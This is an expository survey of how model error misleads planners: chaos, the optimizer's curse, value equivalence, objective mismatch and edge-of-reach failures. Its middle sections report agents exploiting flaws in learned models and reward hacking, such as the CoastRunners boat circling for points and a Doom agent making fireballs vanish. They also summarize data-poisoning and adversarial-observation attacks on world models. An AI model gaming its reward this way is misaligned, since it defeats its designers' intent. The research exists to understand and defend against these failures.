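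They also object that the pond can't illustrate the theorems, because the theorems are about maps that can be run backwards. The logistic map can't be run backwards, since densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

The pond is an even worse example because its two maps are topologically conjugate. This follows from a standard theorem about maps of their shape, since both stretch each half of the range, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, over the whole range. Every start in the freshman's map has a partner in the true map whose future visits the two halves in the same order. The partner of 0.2 is very close to 0.202, which is why the last two columns of the table nearly match. The freshman's map is therefore equivalent to the true one in the sense that structural stability requires, but he is still ruined, because conjugacy pairs each start with a slightly different one and he needed the *same* start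 to have the same future.

Compounding error is enough to explain his losses. Both maps roughly double a small error each week, on average, so an error of 0.005 grows to about 0.64 in seven weeks. Wrong equations therefore make probabilities unreliable only when errors grow fast, which a builder can check for directly. Structural instability adds little to this effect.

**Was the error specially chosen?** Nabergall and colleagues prove that one can add any bounded function to a map and, by scaling the function down enough, keep the largest one-step error as small as one likes. It is therefore unsurprising that some "small" change does great damage, and they see no reason to think that real modelling errors resemble the one in the pond example. Their worry about the measure is fair, since two models can agree closely for one step and still describe quite different processes. But a simpler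 error also ruins the pond forecast. Suppose the freshman's only mistake is to write 4 where the true number is 3.98, which again puts him off by at most 0.005 a week. Starting from 0.2, he is only 0.04 out at week 8, much better than before. By week 11 he is out by 0.22, so in this example the choice of error affects whether the forecast fails in two months or three.

Mayo-Wilson comes closest to the missing general theorem. He calls a set of models structurally chaotic at a given model if, from any fixed start, models arbitrarily close to it can reach any region of the state space, and can do so at every late enough time. He proves that this holds at any continuous chaotic model, provided the set also includes every model that the data can't distinguish from it. An alternative model can match every past observation and then, at some unobserved state, jump to a point very close to where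 the true model would go. Because the system is chaotic, for any region, some point that close leads there. These jumps make some of the alternatives discontinuous, so a scientist who believes that fish populations change smoothly may exclude them. He also proves only that bad models exist nearby, not how likely a modeller is to have one. Mayo-Wilson describes the result as a precise instance of the problem of induction.

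Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail. They claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, errors in its structure place limits in principle on its probability forecasts. This conditional claim is easier to defend than one about nonlinear models in general, but anyone using a particular model still has to find out whether the condition holds and when the limit begins to matter. Nabergall and colleagues accept that model error sometimes matters more than the starting state, as when two weather centres' ensembles differed on whether Hurricane Sandy would reach New York. Lam concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about how widespread the problem is.

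Whether unreliable probabilities lead to bad decisions depends on the decision. *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* (Dethier, 2021) argues that the debate about chaos misses this. The solar system is chaotic, but small differences take about five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so chaos doesn't prevent us from predicting where Mars will be next year. In the pond at week 4, the freshman's 0.82 and the true 0.79 fall in different slots, so he loses the casino. But he would have given the right answer to a warden who only wanted to know whether the pond would be more than half full.

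Small errors can also lead to very different conclusions when the system is not chaotic. An orbit that is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus implies a force that falls with the square of the distance. If the Sun were at the centre of the ellipse instead, the same reasoning would give a force that grows in proportion to distance. For the nearly circular orbits of most planets, astronomers could hardly distinguish the two cases with seventeenth-century instruments. Dethier calls a conclusion *safe* if it would still hold under the other assumptions that the evidence leaves open. A thermometer reading of −5°C is safer evidence of frost than one of −1°C, because the thermometer may be off by a degree or two. A planner can apply the same test by checking whether its chosen action would still work if the model were as wrong as it plausibly could be.

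### Optimal only inside the model

In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) describe people who skip that check as being in "model-land", an imaginary world in which the simulation is perfect. There, the plan with the best simulated result is the best plan, and the share of runs in which an event happens is its probability. Neither has to be true in the real world, and an event that the model cannot produce gets a probability of zero however many runs one makes.

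They overstate the mathematics when they write that with a slightly wrong model even the best probability forecasts will be "wildly wrong", and they credit this claim to Smale, whose theorem does not establish it. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the claim. They separate *weather-like* tasks, where a forecaster can compare many predictions with what happened, from *climate-like* ones, where the decision has to come before any such comparison. Forecasters can use the comparisons in a weather-like task to see how far ahead the model is worth using, but in a climate-like task they need expert judgement about how far to trust it.

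Their example of such a judgement comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In climate models, 90% of the results for global temperature in 2100 fell within a certain range, but the panel's experts put the chance of the real temperature falling there at only about two in three. That raises the chance of a temperature outside the range from 10% to about 33%. An insurer who priced that outcome at the models' odds would expect to pay out more than three times what it collected. The experts' figure is rough, but it accounts for the possibility that the models are all wrong in the same way, which more runs of the same models would never reveal.

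Thompson and Smith support using models where their forecasts are reliable enough. They worked with a network of aid organisations that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and where to send it. A forecast of a 2018 heatwave in Pakistan was reliable enough to act on several days ahead. For some other hazards, they expect the forecasts to contain almost no information, and they advise the network to ignore them and decide on other grounds, even if no better forecast exists.

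### Short plans and long ones

The pond is a weather-like task, and the freshman could have caught his mistake in a week. He predicted a density of 0.640, and it was 0.635. His sensor is accurate to 0.0002, so errors in the two readings could explain a gap of at most about 0.0007, and the actual gap is more than six times that. If he restarts the model from a new measurement every Monday, its predictions for the week ahead are never off by more than 0.005, plus a little for sensor error, so any plan he can revise weekly is at little risk. The same is true for a learned planner that replans every few steps, as long as no early action is irreversible.

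A better model helps surprisingly little when a plan commits now to something many steps away. If errors double each week, halving the model's one-step error extends useful forecasts by one week, and making the model a hundred times more accurate extends them by between six and seven weeks. The same arithmetic applies to sensor error, so past some point improving either the model or the sensor alone is pointless. Where errors die out, as with a ball settling in a bowl, there may be no such limit. The number of steps in a plan therefore matters less than how often errors double along the way.

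Some long plans don't depend on the exact path. When Frigg and colleagues extended their forecasts to weeks 16 and 32, the apprentices' distributions began to look alike again, as both approached the pond's long-run pattern. In either map, the density is above 0.9 in about one week out of five. The freshman can't predict whether week 30 will be one of them, but he knows enough to decide to buy a pump instead of hiring one. Frigg and colleagues warn that similar maps don't always have the same long-run pattern, and that a system whose conditions keep changing, such as the climate, may not have one.

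## Why planners choose the actions their model overrates

A planner uses its model to score many plans and acts on the one with the highest score. A plan can score highest because it is good or because the model overrates it, so the chosen plan tends to be worse than its score suggests. This happens even if the model's score for each individual plan is right on average.

### The best of many noisy estimates

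Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and studied it in business decisions. It can also occur when a robot plans a route. Suppose the robot compares ten routes that are all truly worth 50 points, and its model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10 points. No single score is biased, but the robot picks the route with the highest score, which averages about 65, and gets only 50 points when it drives that route.

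The gap widens as the robot considers more routes:

| Routes compared | Overestimate of the winner (standard deviations) | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 65 | 50 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 75 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 82 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 89 | 50 |

If F(x) is the chance that one error is below x, the chance that n independent errors are all below x is F(x)ⁿ. With 10,000 routes, the largest error therefore tends to be near the level that only one error in 10,000 exceeds, which is 3.7 standard deviations. The largest error grows slowly with the number of routes because large normal errors are rare. A CEM search with 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds scores 9,000 candidates, which puts it near the bottom of the table, but only roughly, because its candidates resemble one another and so their errors are not independent.

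The optimizer's curse can occur even when errors are neither normally distributed nor independent. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let A be the plan with the highest score and B the plan that is truly best. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's, so A's error (its score minus its true value) is at least as high as B's. B is the same plan whatever the errors are, and its score is right on average, so its error averages zero. A's error therefore averages zero or more.

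The overestimate is nearly at its worst when the plans are equally good, because the planner is then choosing only on the basis of errors. With three equal plans, the chosen plan looks better than it is by 0.85 standard deviations. If the plans' true values are one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and the overestimate falls to 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, it is only 0.07. Smith and Winkler originally printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in their simulation, which they corrected in 2007.

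An error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change which one the planner chooses. If the robot's model overrates every route by 20 points, the best route still ranks first. Smith and Winkler give the example of an oil company comparing ways to develop one field. If the company overestimates the oil in the ground, every option looks too good. They also work out a case in which an analyst compares two equally good options and is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by a fixed amount. The chosen option is overrated 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only half the time if both options always have the same error, in which case its estimated value is correct on average.

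A shared error can still mislead a planner about whether to act at all. A robot that overestimates its grip by the same amount on every route may rank the routes correctly but set out when it should have stayed parked, because the error doesn't affect the value of staying parked.

### How more search can make a plan worse

More search often helps. Suppose the routes' true values also vary, with a standard deviation s, and the errors have a standard deviation e. If both are normal and independent, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is

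s² / (s² + e²).

When s and e are both 10 points, half of the predicted advantage is real. The best-looking of ten routes is worth about 61 on average, and the best-looking of 10,000 is worth about 77, although the model predicts 104. Searching more routes still raises the real value, but by less than the model predicts.

It can lower the real value when some candidates are both worse and harder to predict than the rest. Suppose nine routes in ten resemble the training data. They are worth 50 points each, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 2. The tenth is unlike anything in the data. Such routes are worth only 30, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 10. If all the errors are independent, the results are:

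| Routes compared | Chance of choosing an unfamiliar route | Average predicted value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 53 | 50 |
| 100 | 6% | 55 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 34% | 58 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 94% | 62 | 31 |

As a search grows, its chance of finding an unfamiliar route that the model overrates enough for the planner to choose goes from slim to nearly certain. The predicted value rises at every step, so someone watching only the model's scores would think the search was going well.

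The braking robot had the same problem without any randomness. A planner that considered only speeds up to 5 m/s would have made the best choice. The additional options of 6, 7 and 8 m/s were all bad, but the model rated each of them above that choice.

Real planners show signs of this. In *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), predicted error kept falling over 90 steps of search in a simulated maze, while the real error barely changed after the first ten. In a much smaller test, *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) gave a planner 4, 8 or 12 rounds of improvement at one decision, and the planner solved 9, 8 and 7 of 16 trials, respectively. All the extra failures came from one scene, so the trend may mean little. The robot planner in *Back on Track* (2026) reduces the exploitation of model errors, but does not end it, by sampling actions near those of an already trained policy,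 in directions that the recorded data support.

Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as a noisy measurement and using Bayes' rule to combine it with a prior estimate. If the true values and errors are normally distributed, this means multiplying each route's apparent advantage by the share s²/(s² + e²). When the share is the same for every route, the correction removes the bias from the prediction but leaves the choice unchanged. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. In the example with unfamiliar routes, a score of 62 for one of them should shrink to 30, since every such route is worth 30 and the rest is error. As Ben-Haim points out, the probabilities are hard to obtain. A planner would have to know how large its model's errors are on routes that nobody has tried.

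### An agent that won only in its learned game

Engineers met this problem long before they trained neural networks to play games. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces talk of "exploiting" a model's uncertain regions back to at least 1996, and notes that robot controllers tuned in simulators routinely exploited flaws in the simulated physics. The phrase "model exploitation" became standard only after 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the best-known case in *World Models* (not the 2026 survey of the same title).

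Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and fitted a model that predicted the next latent state and whether the player would die. They then trained an agent entirely inside this model.

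In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all during some rounds. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could sometimes move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that the agent found such tricks easily because it could read the model's hidden state, a set of internal numbers that players of the real game can't see.

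Their main defence was to make the learned game more random. A setting called *temperature* controls how much the model's sampled predictions vary. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
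| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent scored almost perfectly in the learned game but no better than random play in the real one. The model's monsters never fired at that temperature, whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have scored about 2,100 in the learned game, and training gave the agent no reason to dodge. The agent hardly had to exploit anything, although researchers often cite this row as the clearest example of exploitation. The vanishing fireballs are a better example because they depended on the agent's actions.

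Randomness helps against such tricks because a trick that needs one exact response from the model fails when the response varies. The drop at a temperature of 1.30 suggests that too much randomness makes the learned game too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best temperature only by testing the agents in the real game. Such tests are easy to run in Doom, but a robot's builders may be using a model to avoid real-world tests.

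### Two policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns this idea into an exact definition. Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π, meaning the total discounted reward it earns on average, and let Ĵ(π) be the value the model predicts for it. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

For the braking robot, approaching at 5 m/s earns 5 points, and approaching at 8 m/s earns −92 because the robot crashes. The model correctly predicts 5 points for the slower approach but predicts 8 for the faster one. It therefore ranks the two approaches in the wrong order, which makes it exploitable.

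The definition concerns only the order in which the model ranks policies. A model that overrates every policy by a thousand points is not exploitable, because the order stays the same. Even tiny errors can make a model exploitable if two policies are close enough in value for those errors to reverse their order.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that includes a region in which the probability of each action in each state can vary a little, independently of the others. If neither the true dynamics nor the model gives all the policies in the set the same value, the model either ranks every policy exactly as the true dynamics do or reverses the order of at least one pair. A model with some wrong transitions can still rank every policy correctly, for instance if it only confuses states that are equally good. But most errors that affect values change the ranking somewhere.

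A small example shows why. A delivery robot passes two junctions on each trip, and each has a shortcut that sometimes saves a minute. The first shortcut works 60% of the time and the second 40%. The robot's model has the second right but puts the first at 50%. If the robot takes the first shortcut with probability p and the second with probability q, it saves 0.6p + 0.4q minutes on average, and the model predicts 0.5p + 0.4q. (The trip is short, so the example ignores discounting.)

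| Policy | True saving (minutes) | Predicted saving (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, q = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| p = 0.8, q = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| p = 1, q = 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The model correctly predicts that both shortcuts are worth taking, but a small error in their relative value is enough to reverse the ranking of the first two policies.

The proof generalises this. At any policy, one direction of change raises the true value fastest and one raises the predicted value fastest. If these directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other, which gives a reversed pair. If they coincide everywhere, the two rankings are the same. The full proof also covers policies where one of the values has zero gradient, using the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities.

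The theorem still holds when bad policies are excluded. It applies to the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best one, and to policies that are almost deterministic. For the delivery robot, the policy with p = 1 and q = 0.87 actually saves slightly more time than the one with p = 0.9 and q = 1, but the model ranks them the other way round. This mistake loses less than a hundredth of a minute, though, and no reversal among nearly optimal policies can make a large difference.

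A reversed pair also does no harm if the planner picks neither policy. The delivery robot's planner correctly takes both shortcuts every time, despite the reversals elsewhere in its ranking. The theorem proves that reversed pairs exist, but not how many there are or how much harm they do. The optimizer's curse makes them more worrying, because searching for the highest score tends to select a policy that the model overrates.

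The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, which excludes a robot whose position can take any value. It covers large sets of policies that act partly at random, whereas a planner like CEM compares a finite list of fixed action sequences. For finite lists, the paper finds no simple rule for when a model can avoid reversals.

### A wrong model or a wrong reward

Exploiting a model resembles *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such surprises, retells the case of an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, crashing and catching fire. Its scores averaged 20% higher than those of human players, though it never finished the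 race. The agent failed because the points were a poor measure of racing well, not because it was mistaken about how boats move.

Researchers had earlier defined reward hacking in terms of reversed rankings too, comparing a true reward with a substitute reward instead of the true dynamics with a model. The theorem about reversed pairs covers both problems, and their main result about reward hacking is a special case of it.

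When a wrong model makes an agent prefer the worse of two policies, a wrong reward could have caused the same preference. Suppose the true dynamics favour π and the model favours π′. An agent with the true dynamics would also prefer π′ if its reward for each action in each state were how much more often π′ takes that action there than π does, with later visits discounted. Under this reward, π′ beats π by the sum of the squared differences in discounted visits, which is always positive. So a tester who saw only that an agent preferred the worse policy could not tell whether its model or its reward was wrong.

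An error in the reward can cause mistakes that no error in the dynamics could. Suppose a robot earns a point whenever it presses a red button, whatever happens next, but its designers wanted it to press a blue one. The wrong reward ranks pressing red above pressing blue, the reverse of what the designers wanted. No error in the dynamics could reverse this ranking, because the value of pressing a button does not depend on what follows.

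Reward hacking is also easier to rule out when an agent has a finite list of policies. Outside some degenerate cases, there is always a substitute reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair, for example by treating two unequal policies as tied. Models have no such guarantee because there is less freedom to adjust them. Rewards can be any numbers, and a policy's value is a weighted sum of them, whereas transition probabilities must add up to one and affect the value in a more complicated way.

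### How far ahead it is safe to plan

Tiny reversals hardly matter, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε. A model is *ε-exploitable* if there are two policies for which the true dynamics favour one by more than ε and the model favours the other by more than ε. This can't happen if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than the *safe horizon*

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

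Here each reward lies between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any one step.

The formula follows from the tight version of the simulation lemma, which limits the error in any policy's predicted value to B. If the true dynamics and the model disagree about two policies by more than ε each, the two gaps add up to more than 2ε. But the error for each policy is at most B, so the gaps can add up to at most 2B. Such disagreement is therefore impossible when B is no larger than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives H.

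With a tolerance of 1, which is the most a policy can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 then allows a horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. These are the horizons for some other tolerances:

| One-step error δ | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 74 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 | 227 |

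Making the horizon about ten times as long requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. A slightly stricter rule in the paper, meant for quick estimates, is that the horizon should stay below √(ε/δ). At Dreamer's effective horizon of 333 steps, a tolerance ε of 1 would require a model error δ below about nine in a million.

Dreamer works without such a guarantee because the formula describes the worst case. Some models become exploitable as soon as the horizon exceeds H, so nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions. But most models may be far from that worst case.

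The word "safe" also slightly overstates the guarantee. The definition rules out cases where the model scores the wrong policy higher by a clear margin, but the model may still score a much worse policy slightly higher. Within the safe horizon, the resulting loss can reach twice the tolerance. With a horizon of 11 and a tolerance of 1, a planner could lose up to 2 of a possible 11 points.

The larger obstacle is finding δ. It has to cover every state and action, including untried ones, so a builder can't measure it from recorded data. Total variation is also a poor measure of error for continuous quantities. If a robot will certainly stop after 3 metres and its model predicts 2.99 with certainty, the model has put all its probability on the wrong outcome. δ is then 1, and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is only two steps, although the prediction is off by just a centimetre. The formula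 is most useful for showing how fast the required accuracy rises with the horizon.

### Attackers who look for the same errors

A planner runs into its model's errors while searching for high scores. An attacker can look for these errors deliberately, or create new ones, by altering the model's training data or the observations the planner starts from.

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) took models trained on a million clean records and altered a tenth of the 5,000 records used in a later update. On 12 simulated control tasks, the planner's average reward fell by 4% to 25%. At the main setting, the changes were small enough that the detectors they tried mostly missed them. On two of the tasks, though, random changes did at least as much harm as carefully chosen ones. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns that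 such damage can spread when a corrupted model generates training data for other systems.

Altered observations can instead give the planner a wrong starting state while the learned dynamics stay the same. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, tested this on three simulated tasks. They compared a sequence of actions suited to the real scene with one suited to a different scene. After they slightly altered the image, the model ranked the unsuitable sequence higher in 63% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. They then retrained the part of the model that turns images into latent states so that altered and original images gave similar states, which cut the rate to between 7% and 15%. Rathbun and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the model's weights and do not know how well the attack would work without it.

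## Whether the learned dynamics are to blame when a plan fails

A learned model's predictions are always somewhat wrong, but those errors may not be why a plan failed. Some errors don't change any decision, and a planner can fail even when its predictions are perfect. In a simulator, researchers can test whether the learned model is responsible by replacing it with the simulator's own dynamics and keeping the rest of the planner the same. One group that tried this found that most of the failures remained, while another found that its agents performed far worse.

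### Errors that change no decision

Suppose the braking robot can approach at 4, 5 or 6 m/s, and should go as fast as it can while still stopping within 3 metres. Its builders have two models to choose from:

| Speed (m/s) | True distance (m) | Model A (m) | Model B (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.6 |

Model A's predictions are off by 23 centimetres on average and Model B's by a metre. Yet with Model A the robot picks 6 m/s and crashes, while with Model B it picks 5 m/s, the best choice. Model B's errors are large, but none moves a prediction across the 3-metre limit.

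Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured this effect in a simulated grid world. They compared 55 models whose errors fell on different parts of the state, only some of which mattered for the task. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% had planning success rates of 97% and 37%. Total error predicted success poorly (a rank correlation of −0.25, where −1 would be perfect), but error on the parts that mattered predicted it well (−0.84). The researchers knew which parts mattered because they had designed the world, whereas a robot's builders usually have to guess.

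Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact definition of a model that is good enough for its purpose. Many planners work by repeatedly updating a function v that says how good each state is. For a given policy, one such *Bellman update* replaces v(s) with

average of [r(s, a) + γv(s′)],

where the average runs over the policy's actions and the model's next states. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses nothing else will get the same answers from either model.

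For the braking robot, let v be −100 if the robot has hit the wall and 0 otherwise. Model B gives the same update as the true dynamics at all three speeds, so it is value equivalent to them for this v. Model A is not, because it fails to predict the crash at 6 m/s.

If the robot also earns a bonus for stopping close to the wall, Model B no longer qualifies, since it is wrong about every distance. So a model that works for one task may not work for another. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. In a world with n states, ruling out everything except the true dynamics takes n functions, none a weighted sum of the others, and one policy per action.

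Ordinary training can also miss an equivalent model that was available. Suppose the builders allow only straight-line models, and have ten thousand runs at each of 1, 2 and 3 m/s but only one at each whole speed from 4 to 8. Least squares (which is maximum likelihood if the measurement errors are normal) fits the slow runs closely and predicts that the robot will stop in about 2.9 metres from 8 m/s, so the robot crashes again. The line v − 2.5 fits the data far worse, and gives negative distances at 1 and 2 m/s, but it puts all eight speeds on the correct side of the 3-metre limit.

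Grimm and colleagues trained models of limited capacity on a few small problems, including a four-room maze and a cart that balances a pole. Training for value equivalence generally led to better policies than training for maximum likelihood, especially when capacity was lowest. They see MuZero's learned model as an example of this principle.

### Trained to predict, used to choose

Most builders still train their models to predict the next state and then use them to collect reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the resulting problem *objective mismatch*, meaning that better predictions need not earn the agent more reward. They compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of a cart and pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal. Models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward when likelihood was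 measured on recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data covering the whole range of states.

Researchers also deliberately damaged a cart-and-pole model that had yielded a reward of 176 when used for planning. They adjusted only its output layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood the model assigned to the data. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a model can predict well and still lead to bad plans, but not that ordinary training often produces such a model.

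*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary training. Three runs on the task of pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) ended with similar prediction errors, the highest about 16% above the lowest, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all the paper's runs, prediction error had almost no rank correlation with success (0.024). Predictive accuracy on the states that the planner's own candidates reached was more informative, with a correlation of 0.62. You, Zhang and colleagues explain this with a bound. The chosen plan can be worse than the best candidate by at most twice the largest error in any candidate's predicted cost. Average error on recorded data is a poor guide to that largest error when the candidates go outside the data.

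The near-zero correlation is uncertain because it rests on only three runs per method, as they acknowledge. A larger comparison found that prediction error is of some use to a builder. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, gave several versions of a model the same 128 candidate plans and ran every candidate in the simulator, so that only the models' choices could differ. They trained six released models further, using three methods on each. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but the choice of plan clearly improved in only seven.

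Further training cut the prediction error by 23% in two of the 18 cases, but it improved the model's choices in only one of them. In that case, on PushT, it closed half the gap between the model's choices and choices based on the true outcomes. In the other, which involved moving a cube, most of the error that training removed was common to all the candidates, and such error hardly affects their order.

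Lu and colleagues therefore measure the error in the predicted costs that remains after the best possible shift and rescaling. Reductions in this remaining error predicted better choices on new test states with a rank correlation of 0.82. Reductions in plain prediction error also predicted better choices, but less strongly, with a correlation of 0.61.

Error shared by all candidate plans can still change which one a planner chooses. If the planner scores candidates by squared distance to the goal, shifting all the predictions by the same amount is like moving the goal. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the shared error from the differences between candidates, and used the true outcomes to correct each part separately. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences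 led to better choices than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. But in a separate study with another model, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks.

Comparing prediction errors across models can be misleading when each model learns its own latent states. A model that encodes every image as nearly the same list of numbers can predict the next list almost perfectly. *VPFlow* (2026) reports such a *collapse* on a cube task after a model was trained to predict its own latent states. Across four data sets, this kind of training cut prediction error by one to eight orders of magnitude but never improved the success rate, which fell from 79.2% to zero on the cube task. This is an extreme case, because many other systems have a safeguard against collapse and this architecture had none.

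### What happened when the dynamics were perfect

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent from recordings alone. A common recipe fits a model to the recordings, runs rollouts from recorded states, and trains a policy and a critic on the imagined steps. The rollouts are short, often just a few steps, to limit compounding error. Many methods also subtract a penalty from the reward wherever several copies of the model disagree.

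If model errors were the only problem with this recipe, replacing the learned model with the true dynamics would fix it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on three simulated bodies. The table shows some of the results, where a score of 100 is roughly expert performance. MOBILE was the leading existing method, and RAVL is the method they proposed.

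| Body and recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

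MOBILE's average score across all nine data sets fell from 96.7 to 38.5 when perfect dynamics replaced its learned model. Scores for the half-cheetah mostly held up, while those for the other two bodies mostly fell sharply.

The trouble lies in how the critic learns. After each imagined step from s to s′, training moves the critic's estimate for s towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where Q is the critic's own estimate and a′ is the action the policy would take next. Suppose the recordings cover the first 5 metres of a corridor, the robot moves up to 1 metre per step, and each rollout lasts three steps. A rollout can get past the 7-metre mark only on its last step. Training uses the critic's estimate for the 8-metre mark to update the estimate for 7 metres, but it never updates the estimate for 8 metres, because no rollout continues from there.

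Sims and colleagues call these places *edge-of-reach states*. If the critic happens to assign the 8-metre mark a value of 1,000, then with γ = 0.99 the value at 7 metres becomes about 990, and the error spreads back along the corridor. The policy learns to head for the 8-metre mark regardless of what is there. Because the critic is a network, raising its estimate at 7 metres also tends to raise its estimate at 8, so the values can keep growing.

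Exploitation of the model can't explain this collapse. The critic's values grew so large that only rewards of around a hundred million per step could have produced them, while the model's rewards stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues also reproduced the collapse in a simple two-dimensional world with exact dynamics, where each action moves the agent by a chosen amount. When they supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states in training, the problem was completely fixed.

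Copies of perfect dynamics never disagree, so replacing the model also removed MOBILE's penalty, which slightly confounds the comparison. The penalty was meant to guard against model error, but it had also been keeping the policy away from unfamiliar states, including most edge-of-reach states. The collapse therefore doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest of their value estimates, which tend to differ most where training has never corrected them. With this fix, the average score was 93.8 with learned models and 96.0 with the true dynamics, so on these data sets the true dynamics added about two points once the value estimates were sound. Sims and colleagues point out that learned models are already very accurate on this benchmark, and that dynamics errors could matter more elsewhere. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning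 Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) addresses the same problem with rollouts that continue for as long as the model seems reliable.

Planners that search at the moment of acting often have no critic, so they need a separate test. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, ran one on two tasks with image observations. In Two-Room, an agent has to get through a doorway to a goal in the next room, and in OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a block to a target. They replaced the predictions with the simulator's own dynamics and kept the image encoder, the cost and the amount of search, which was 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds of CEM. They also tried keeping the learned model and adding guidance from recorded demonstrations:

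| Task | Learned model | True dynamics | Learned model with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% | 99.2% |
| OGBench-Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 94.7% |

Each figure comes from 600 episodes. The drop on Two-Room is 13 episodes, which could easily be chance. On OGBench-Cube, perfect dynamics removed about a third of the failures, so the learned model was partly to blame. The demonstrations removed more than four-fifths of the failures without changing the model.

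Gao and colleagues then used the true dynamics to check the candidates from the failed episodes. In 86 of the 87 failures on Two-Room and 127 of the 139 on OGBench-Cube, CEM's samples contained no sequence that would have reached the goal at either of the two recorded decisions. When there were candidates that would have worked, the cost nearly always ranked one of them first. Gao and colleagues conclude that the search was the bottleneck.

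That's likely, but an empty set of candidates doesn't prove it. CEM samples its next round around the plans with the lowest costs, so a misleading cost can steer it away from the good ones. Separating the two explanations requires finding a plan that works and checking what cost the planner would have given it. The experiment also covers only two tasks at one level of search. Gao and colleagues left out PushT because of a problem with its simulator's physics.

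### Search failures and scoring failures

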